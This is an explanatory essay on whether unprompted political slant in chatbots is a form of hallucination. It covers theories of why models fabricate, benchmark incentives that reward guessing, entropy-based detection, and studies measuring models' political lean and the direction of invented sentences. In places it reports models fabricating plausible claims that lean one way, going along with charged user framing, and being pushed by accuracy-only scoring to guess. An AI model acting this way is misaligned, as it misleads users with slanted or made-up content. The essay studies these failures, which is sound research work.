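# Is unprompted ideological slant in language models a kind of hallucination?

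## What counts as hallucination and what counts as slant

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. People often complain that these models invent facts, such as book titles, dates and court rulings, and that their answers on political subjects sometimes favour one side, even when the person asking only wanted information. Researchers call the invention of facts hallucination. The political lean has several names, of which slant is the plainest.

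Most researchers treat hallucination and slant as separate problems. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article about a 2025 study of how users perceive political lean in chatbots mentions partisan bias as a problem in addition to inaccuracies and hallucinations. But models produce both by the same next-word process and in the same fluent, confident prose, which raises the question of whether slant is simply hallucination about politics.

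### How developers make a model

In pretraining, developers have a model predict each word in a very large body of text (web pages, books, articles, computer code) from the words before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false, or as fair or unfair. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the style of its opening. Given the first lines of a party manifesto, for example, it produces more manifesto. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as learning the distribution of language in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The training text also contains a great deal of political argument.

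Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues. People or other models then rate alternative answers, and more training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The company may also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation.

Ideological slant and a tendency to make things up could each come from the text that developers collect, the answers that raters prefer or the instructions that the company writes. We therefore cannot tell from the training process alone whether the two failures have the same source.

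### Two definitions of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish and keeps the errors that a reader might believe. In their opening example, they asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. An error whose content changes from one attempt to the next is a confabulation.

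A hallucination is ordinarily a plausible statement that is either false or unsupported by a given source. Kalai and colleagues follow earlier taxonomies in separating intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, one model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. These errors are intrinsic because the user had supplied the word. When a model summarises a document, the usual standard is stricter than contradiction, and a sentence that the document does not support counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

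Under a rival definition, which Kalai and colleagues mention and many others use, a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their theoretical results cover both definitions because their proofs assume error-free training data, in which no false statement could be grounded. Real training data contains errors, and a model that repeats a widespread myth produces a falsehood that is well grounded in that data. The falsehood is a hallucination under the first definition but not under the rival one, and the same may be true of a good deal of political slant.

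### What slant is, and when it is unprompted

Slant is a consistent lean towards one political side in what a model claims, what it emphasises, how it words things or which sources it picks. One lopsided answer may be an accident, so only a pattern across many answers counts as slant.

A lean can meet this definition without being a fault. In *IssueBench*, a collection of about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) define issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, and add that people would want a model to have such a bias on some issues. In June 2026, for example, the Washington Post asked six models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Google's Gemini offered an argument in favour. The other five had a stance, but few readers would want their makers to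 correct it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a more detailed definition, which the company wrote for its own testing. It lists five forms of bias. A model may dismiss the user's viewpoint in political terms, amplify it with charged language, or present political opinions as its own. It may also cover one perspective and omit others where several are legitimate, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, or decline a political question without good reason. None of the five requires a false statement, and OpenAI says slant can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

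Slant is unprompted when the request neither asked for a political view nor signalled one. OpenAI's test questions illustrate the distinction, with five versions for each topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user declares that the country is being invaded and asks why the military is not making the border safer. A model shows unprompted slant if it answers the neutral question with one side's arguments. If it adopts the invasion language when answering the charged question, it may only be going along with the user. Some audits have found that the lean they measure changes with who seems to be asking.

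### Four answers to one question

Suppose a city raised its minimum wage in 2019. Afterward, the lowest-paid workers earned more per hour, and restaurants gave their youngest staff fewer hours. Someone asks a chatbot what happened after the rise. The question is neutral, but the answer can go wrong in two independent ways.

| | Covers both effects | Covers one side |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Low-paid workers earned more per hour. Restaurants gave their youngest staff fewer hours." | "Low-paid workers earned more per hour." |
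| False | "After the rise in 2017, low-paid workers earned more per hour, and restaurants gave their youngest staff fewer hours." | "Low-paid workers earned more per hour, and nobody lost any hours." |

The wrong date is a hallucination that favours no political side. The claim that nobody lost any hours is also a hallucination, but it favours supporters of the rise. If a model's false statements repeatedly favoured that side, the model would show both hallucination and slant.

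The hard case is the true answer that mentions only pay. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in it, because it is slanted by what it omits. A reply that mentioned only the lost hours would be just as true and would lean the other way. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire, distinguishes bias from hallucination on the ground that bias "cannot be caught through data verification". That is right for the answer about pay but too broad as a general statement, since checking the data would catch the biased claim that nobody lost hours.

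One reply to Exler and colleagues is that a one-sided answer can imply something false. Someone who asks what happened and hears only about pay will reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing else important happened. Philosophers of language call this kind of suggested but unstated conclusion an implicature. If we counted false implicatures as falsehoods, the one-sided answer would be a hallucination. But every short answer leaves things out and suggests some wrong conclusion, so the term would then cover nearly all summaries. We would need a separate theory of fairness to decide which omissions matter, and the word "hallucination" would add nothing to it.

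### Three senses of "a kind of"

The claim that slant is a kind of hallucination can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The claim that slant is a kind of hallucination can be a claim about definitions, in which case the answer depends on the definition one chooses and not on a discovery about models. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, a one-sided answer counts only when it is false. If a hallucination is text without grounding in the training data, then slant that a model has picked up from that data is close to the opposite of hallucination, because the data supports the lean. One could also stipulate a wider category, as a proposal for a class of "unfairness hallucinations" does.

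Calling slant a kind of hallucination can be a claim about effects on the reader, and here the two are alike, since either can leave someone with a wrong picture of the world and no warning. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, from 2023 and 2026, in which opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing. But in the Stanford study, users of both parties did notice a left-leaning slant in popular models, while a reader has no way of noticing that an unfamiliar birthday is wrong. Similar effects can also have different causes, so they are little help in deciding what to repair.

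The claim can also be about causes, that whatever makes a model invent a birthday also makes it leave out the lost hours. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how we define hallucination. If the cause is shared, work on hallucination will also reduce slant, even if nobody is trying to reduce it. If it isn't, a company could eliminate almost all invented facts and still ship a slanted model.

### Five tests for a common cause

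How would anyone find out? Five kinds of evidence bear on it.

1. Same origin in training. Researchers can measure both failures in a base model and then again after each step of post-training. A common cause predicts that the two appear at the same stage, from the same sort of data. If slant jumps at a step that leaves invention unchanged, that counts against it.

2. Joint occurrence. The failures should turn up together, in the same models, on the same topics and above all in the same answers. Separate totals cannot settle this. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the firm Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The biased answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok, which had the highest error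 rate at nearly 52%, tilted mainly to the right. Both failures were plainly common, but we would need to know how often they fell in the same answer, and whether that was more often than chance. Even then a third factor, such as an obscure topic, might produce both.

3. Same internal machinery. Researchers can record the activity inside a model while it writes and look for patterns that accompany each failure. Overlap would be suggestive, though unrelated behaviours can share parts, as singing and coughing share a pair of lungs.

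4. Interventions. A researcher changes something that controls one failure and watches the other. This is the strongest of the five, because the researcher brings the change about and does not have to guess what caused it. The main danger is a crude intervention that damages the model in general and so moves everything.

5. Same remedy. Developers reduce hallucination by, for instance, giving a model documents to consult or rewarding it for admitting uncertainty. If slant falls too, that is some evidence of a common cause, but only some, since one remedy can work by two routes.

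The results may be mixed, and they may differ between kinds of slant. For example, false claims that favour a side could share a cause with other false claims, while one-sided selection of true claims could have a different cause.

### How slanted current models are

Before looking for causes it helps to know how large the effect is. Three recent measurements give very different impressions.

The lowest figure is OpenAI's own, from October 2025. The company tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics and had another model, GPT-5 thinking, score each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones, with more on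 charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. From a sample of real traffic, the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias.

The Washington Post reached nearly the opposite conclusion in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions written by academic researchers and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model that the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and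 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not replicate the findings.

In the third measurement, Bruinsma and colleagues, in a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, had six models write on 107 policy propositions before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces, speeches and policy briefs, and with three framings (neutral, for and against), which made 148,302 requests in all. The university's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), said that the texts favoured no party. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no difference between parties remained significant after statistical correction.

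The disagreement is clearest for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the Washington Post's test, while the OpenAI model in the Swedish study was the most neutral, writing mainly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions. The tests differ so much that we hardly need to suppose OpenAI changed something between the two versions, though it may have.

One difference is length. A thirty-word limit leaves little room for a second side, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, objected that its model normally has more space for context. But length cannot fully explain the difference, because Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. The requests also differ. In at least some of its questions, the newspaper asked what should be done about issues such as the electoral college or the death penalty, and a model that responds with a recommendation has in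 a sense followed instructions. OpenAI's neutral questions are requests for information, so slant in the answers comes closest to being unprompted. These questions also produced the lowest scores, but OpenAI wrote them, built the model and supplied the grader.

The choice of grader matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic used GPT-5 to check its own automatic graders, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while neutral and helpful in tone, had not engaged with the request. Using a human reader doesn't remove the problem. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the newspaper's test conflict with scientific consensus, so on those questions a two-sided answer might be less accurate.

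OpenAI's figure of 0.01% is also a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If, for illustration, one response in a thousand touched on politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in one in ten political responses. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries.

The Swedish finding that no party stands out does not rule out a lean on particular issues. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model from −2 to +2 on every proposition, and scored the parties −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 throughout, and would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, whatever the parties believed. The distances in the study all fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92, so the finding is about what one would expect from a measure that averages over so many mixed issues.

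The wording of the requests is a second complication. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already asks for one side. No model wrote mainly opposing text on any neutrally framed proposition. On average, the models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), two proposals that point in opposite political directions. That looks more like arguing for whatever the request names than like ideology. Grok 4.3, however, took the conservative side on both, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal, and it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Washington Post's test. Because this slant appeared in two quite different tests, it is one of the firmer findings of slant on a single issue.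 Still, an automatic classifier did the Swedish scoring, and the researchers had not finished checking it against human coders.

### Forced questionnaires and open answers

Much of the older evidence for a left lean comes from a different kind of test, the forced questionnaire. Exler and colleagues, for instance, gave models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting-advice tool, and told them to answer Yes, Neutral or No without explanation. All the models came out left of centre, the larger ones more so. Such a test is easy to run and score, but it records how a model answers when it cannot respond as it normally would.

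In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues tested how much the question format affects models' answers. They gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, without the usual instruction to pick an option. Four models never picked one, and even the model that did so most often gave no choice on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63% gave arguments for both sides. When the researchers then asked two of the models for a clear position in free text, the majority answer changed on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in free text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers a likely explanation, acquiescence bias, which is a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents.

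Those models date from early 2024, but the problem has not gone away. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open models in 14 languages, found that wording, language and answer format can all still change a model's measured position. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that the content of the questions also matters, even when models are still forced to choose an answer. On a Swiss questionnaire of general policy proposals, models agreed most with left-wing parties. When Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referenda and asked for a yes or no, most were closest to centre and centre-right parties. Mistral Large voted no on 83% of the referenda, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. In the Swedish writing tasks, the same version of Mistral did not produce mainly opposing text on any of the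 neutrally framed propositions.

A model can therefore lean one way when forced to vote and the opposite way when asked to write something, and its answer to a plain question about the minimum wage may match neither. Open answers like the last are the most useful for studying causes, because they can contain both hallucination and unprompted slant, and a researcher can score the same sentences separately for truth and slant.

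## Guessing when the model lacks the fact

The simplest possible shared cause of hallucination and slant is ignorance. A model that lacks a fact writes something plausible anyway, and when the subject is politics, the result might be a slanted answer. There is an unusually exact theory of how ignorance leads to hallucination, so we can check whether it also applies to slant.

### Why a base model makes things up

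Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the current version of the theory in Nature, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that a model trained to predict text will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove that doing pretraining well leads to errors. The goal of pretraining is to give each possible text roughly the probability it has in the distribution that the training text came from. A program could avoid stating falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting random passages from its error-free training text, but it would not meet that goal.

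They take all the plausible texts in some domain, such as every sentence of the form "X's birthday is Y", and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Admissions of ignorance count as valid. Then they imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid, where the task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Half the items are valid texts, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

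Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and to label it an error otherwise. The theorem then relates the model's mistakes on the quiz to the mistakes in what it writes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
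- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives this group and the total that the group has in the training distribution.

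The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the quiz. One is to label an error as valid, which happens only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it is at least twice as likely in the model's writing as in the quiz. The other is to label valid texts as errors, which happens when the model gives them very little probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts about the same total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can receive a total of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

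For a person whose birthday the training text never mentions, there are 365 possible birthday sentences, one valid and 364 errors. A model with no information about the date gives each sentence a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them errors. It gets the false half of the quiz right and the true half wrong, so err_iiv is one half. No sentence is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model actually errs 364 times in 365.

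The theorem is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If the model gave the group above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, scaling the whole group up or down would reduce the penalty. In their 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. The guarantee of errors therefore holds for base models, but a finished assistant can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

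### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will lack a fact. Suppose someone catches butterflies and writes down the species of each. The share of catches whose species appears exactly once in the notes is a good estimate of the chance that the next catch will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the text never gave. A base model can't work these out from other people's birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

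The model may well have memorised the facts that appeared only once in its training data, so these need not be the ones it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

The exact lower bound on the error rate is the once-seen share minus δ and two other terms. One is 2/|E|, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The other is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and is about 1.5 points with 100 million examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the 20% case is therefore about 18%. Country capitals all appear many times, so their once-seen share is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any errors on them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

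Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As they raised the once-seen share from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose as well.

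They then deliberately miscalibrated models. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, a small language model, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are built more like today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may start inserting the repeated facts into unrelated text. If the repeated examples favoured one party, the repetition could presumably reduce hallucination while adding slant.

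Missing facts do not explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, although authors and publishers usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

### Why the guessing survives post-training

The theorem does not explain why assistants still make things up, since they can learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. On the tenth, WildBench, an admission of ignorance might get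 3 or 4 points out of 10, and a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

They illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

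In February 2026 they used the same questions to test a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answered each question twice and compared its answers. If the answers agreed, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Net score without check | Net score with check |
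|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check improved every net score and lowered every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that a wrong answer loses three points. With the rule stated, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including a penalty of zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there they used a different check, which never declines and picks the better of the two answers.

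This experiment shows which technique a scoring rule favours. It is plausible that developers have dropped such techniques to protect their accuracy scores, but the experiment does not show that they have.

Accuracy scoring doesn't directly reward a model for picking a political side, because a benchmark needs an answer key and there is none for whether a city should raise its minimum wage. It might contribute to slant indirectly, if a model that learned to commit to one answer on quiz questions did the same on political ones, but the SimpleQA experiments don't show whether this happens.

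### Asking the same question ten times

When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, they got three different dates. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this kind of instability to detect confabulations. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

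Comparing the wording of the answers is not enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compare meanings. They sample ten answers to a question and have a language model judge, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The probability of a group, P(c), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers or, in a simpler variant, its share of the ten answers. Semantic entropy is then

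SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

with the sum running over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they have ten different meanings, it is log 10, or about 2.3. A split of seven to three gives 0.61. A high value is a sign that the model is making something up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often it rated a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true. They also adapted the method to longer texts by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and having GPT-4 answer the questions several times. The same procedure would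 work on a long answer about politics.

The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think such errors have different causes from those it can detect, such as common misconceptions in the training text. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford group behind the method, says there is "no reason to expect that the same mechanism" causes different kinds of error. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

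Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much semantic entropy misses. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's single most likely answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, depending on the model and the questions, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining hallucinations.

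### Resampling a slanted answer

Slant is consistent by definition, so it looks more like the errors that semantic entropy misses. If a chatbot mentions only the higher pay every time someone asks about the city's minimum wage, the entropy is 0 and the method doesn't flag the slant.

Slant and confabulation can overlap, because a model can make up figures arbitrarily and still consistently favor one side. Entropy measures how widely answers are spread, while slant is the direction they lean. If the chatbot has no employment figures for the city, it might invent ten different ones that all show job gains. When we group those answers by meaning, the entropy is 2.3, the highest possible value for ten answers, but it drops to 0 when we group them by which side they help.

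For any political question, researchers could therefore sample a set of answers and calculate the entropy both by meaning and by political side. If slant came only from random guessing, the side would vary along with the details. The limited evidence on unstable political answers suggests otherwise. When Röttger and colleagues switched from multiple choice to free text, all the answers that changed went from agreement to disagreement, whereas random guesses would have changed in both directions.

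Political lean is also more widely shared among models than repeated factual errors are. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. By contrast, all the models that Exler and colleagues tested came out left of centre. The comparison is rough, because models can give many different wrong answers to a trivia question but can lean in only two directions. Still, it suggests that the lean comes from something the models have in common.

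### Why the bound does not cover political views

Unlike an unknown birthday, the arguments for and against gun control appear in the training text a vast number of times, so the once-seen share is close to zero and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must make errors about them. Political views also follow patterns. An author's position on gun control helps predict their position on taxes, whereas one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. In Kalai and colleagues' account, models learn recurring patterns such as spelling and grammar well. A model could pick up a political lean in the same way, because it has plenty of examples.

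The labels are also a problem, because the theorem requires every plausible text to be in either V or E, and "The city should raise its minimum wage again" has no agreed place in either. The true statement that low-paid workers earned more belongs in V, so a model that always gave this answer and never mentioned the lost hours would have an error rate of zero.

The proof of the bound fails if one-sided answers are put into E. The theorem allows any division of the plausible texts, but it assumes that the training distribution contains nothing from E, and real training text is full of one-sided writing. The proof needs this assumption because it treats all the low-probability text in the training distribution as valid.

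On this account, both failures stem from the aim of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text. A model that does this must guess at birthdays it doesn't know, and if 70% of the texts on some issue took one side, it would have to take that side about 70% of the time. Balanced text would remove the slant, but the model would still guess at birthdays even if the text contained no errors.

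The theory does apply to rare political facts, such as the turnout in a minor by-election or a state legislator's vote on a forgotten bill. It predicts that base models will make up such facts, but not which side the errors will favour. In the proofs published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the learner that nearly achieves the lowest possible error rate memorises every answer in its training data. When a question is new, it either declines to answer or picks one of the possible answers uniformly at random. Such guesses would have no political direction unless the list of possible answers was lopsided.

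### Could a lean fill the gap?

The best argument for a link between ignorance and slant is that real models do not guess uniformly at random. A model that has no record of a legislator's vote may still have the legislator's party, which makes one vote much more likely than the other. Statisticians call an expectation held before seeing the evidence a prior. When a model lacks the fact, it has to base its guess on something else, which could be a political lean.

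The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Kalai and colleagues mention, is built around gaps like this. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene after a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who probably planted it. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names either person has made an unsupported claim, which is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. If it repeatedly names the Muslim, its answers are also biased.

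The closest experimental evidence, from Wang, Dong and colleagues' *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), is about surnames. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and linked surnames to attributes with a strength that could be set from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the surname determined the attributes). Then they trained small models on part of the data. As the link grew stronger, the models made more confident errors that followed it, and methods for detecting hallucination, including classifiers based on the model's internal activity, became much less reliable. Wang and colleagues also trained the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but the models did so less often as the link grew stronger. Models with ten times as many parameters did no better.

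Wang and colleagues argue that this is a side effect of learning in general. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a learner that generalises well from its examples will be confident about new cases wherever a strong correlation holds. Guesses would be easy to detect in a learner that only memorised its examples, but it would be almost useless on anything new.

They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, using SimpleQA. The more often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident the model was and the more consistently it repeated the answer. This part of the study is weaker than the surname experiment because names that often appear together may belong to well-documented subjects, on which a model has good reason to be confident.

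When a model lacks a fact, a prior can fill the gap, and the resulting errors can be confident, repeated and tilted in a particular direction, much as slanted falsehoods would be. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues measured political lean. An experiment that used party labels instead of surnames would test the connection more directly.

Even if it succeeded, it would not explain where the lean comes from or why models slant subjects they know well. In the surname experiment, the models learned the link from their training data, and missing facts only allowed it to show. Supplying the right fact would correct that one answer but leave the link in place for the next question. And a model trained on thousands of articles about the minimum wage doesn't lack the facts when it mentions pay but leaves out hours.

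The gap-filling account is therefore most plausible for false political claims about obscure subjects. If it is right, a model's lean should be stronger on subjects it knows less about, and should weaken when the user supplies the missing facts. The model's invented claims should also favour the same side as its other answers. Researchers can check this by scoring fabricated sentences separately from true ones.

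## Which way fabricated sentences lean

If a model fills the gaps in its knowledge with a political lean, the sentences it makes up should favour one side. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Directional Hallucinations*. They had four models answer questions about news articles, picked out the sentences in their answers that the articles did not support, and classified them as left- or right-leaning. About two thirds leaned left.

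### Invented sentences in answers about the news

The study used 21,727 articles from QBias, a collection of US political news from 2012 to 2022 in which experts had labelled each article left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote one neutral question about the main point of each article. It and three other models were then told to answer the question using only the article. ANAH-v2, an automatic detector, compared each sentence of the answers with the article and marked it as supported, unverifiable or contradictory. The researchers counted both unverifiable and contradictory sentences as hallucinations.

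To find which way the hallucinated sentences leaned politically, they trained a classifier on the left and right articles. They gave it only those two labels because a version that could also answer "centre" was much less reliable. They left the centre articles out of this part of the study.

| Model | Sentences hallucinated | Hallucinations labelled left | Same, right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
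| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |

Across all four models, the left share was 67.5%, and it was 63.2% when the article itself leaned right. Hallucination rates differ almost threefold between models, but the left shares are within six points of each other. GPT-4o-mini fabricated about half as much as Llama 3 8B, but its fabrications were labeled left slightly more often. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but whatever makes a model fabricate less doesn't seem to make its fabrications more balanced.

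Wang, Cunningham and colleagues also measured the three open models' uncertainty by calculating the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token and averaging it over the sentence. This measures uncertainty about the next word, whereas semantic entropy measures disagreement between whole answers. The average was 0.639 for hallucinated sentences and 0.323 for supported ones, and each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of hallucination by 40.4. The two averages differ by only about a third of a unit, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. This is still good evidence that models fabricate more when their uncertainty is higher, as the theory of guessing predicts.

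Uncertainty predicted political side much less well. Among DeepSeek's hallucinated sentences, each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a left label by 2.32, and among Llama's by 1.47. Over the same gap of about 0.3 units, the left share would rise from 70% to 75% for DeepSeek and from 64% to 67% for Llama. Mistral's odds ratio was 0.71, in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o-mini's five most likely tokens at each step are available, too few for a useful estimate. A political lean that fills gaps in a model's knowledge would therefore explain DeepSeek's results and, less clearly, Llama's, but not Mistral's, where left labels had no clear link to uncertainty.

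### How far to trust the labels

All the findings about direction depend on the classifier. On articles it had not seen, it recognised 77% of the left ones and 70% of the right ones. Its F1 score, which combines how many items a classifier finds with how many of its labels are right, was 0.74. But the researchers trained it on headlines and article text of up to 256 tokens, then applied it to single sentences written by a model, which contain far fewer clues. If the classifier had partly learned to recognise the house style of particular outlets, a model's sentence might contain no clues at all. The classifier also has to label every invented sentence left or right, even though many, such as one that gives a wrong date, favour neither side.

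The label of a hallucinated sentence matched the side of its source article only 56–58% of the time. Combining those rates with the left shares, we calculate that about 70% of sentences invented from left-leaning articles were labeled left, against 63% of those from right-leaning articles, a difference of seven points. The difference was 47 points for whole articles, where the classifier labeled 77% of left-leaning articles and 30% of right-leaning ones as left.

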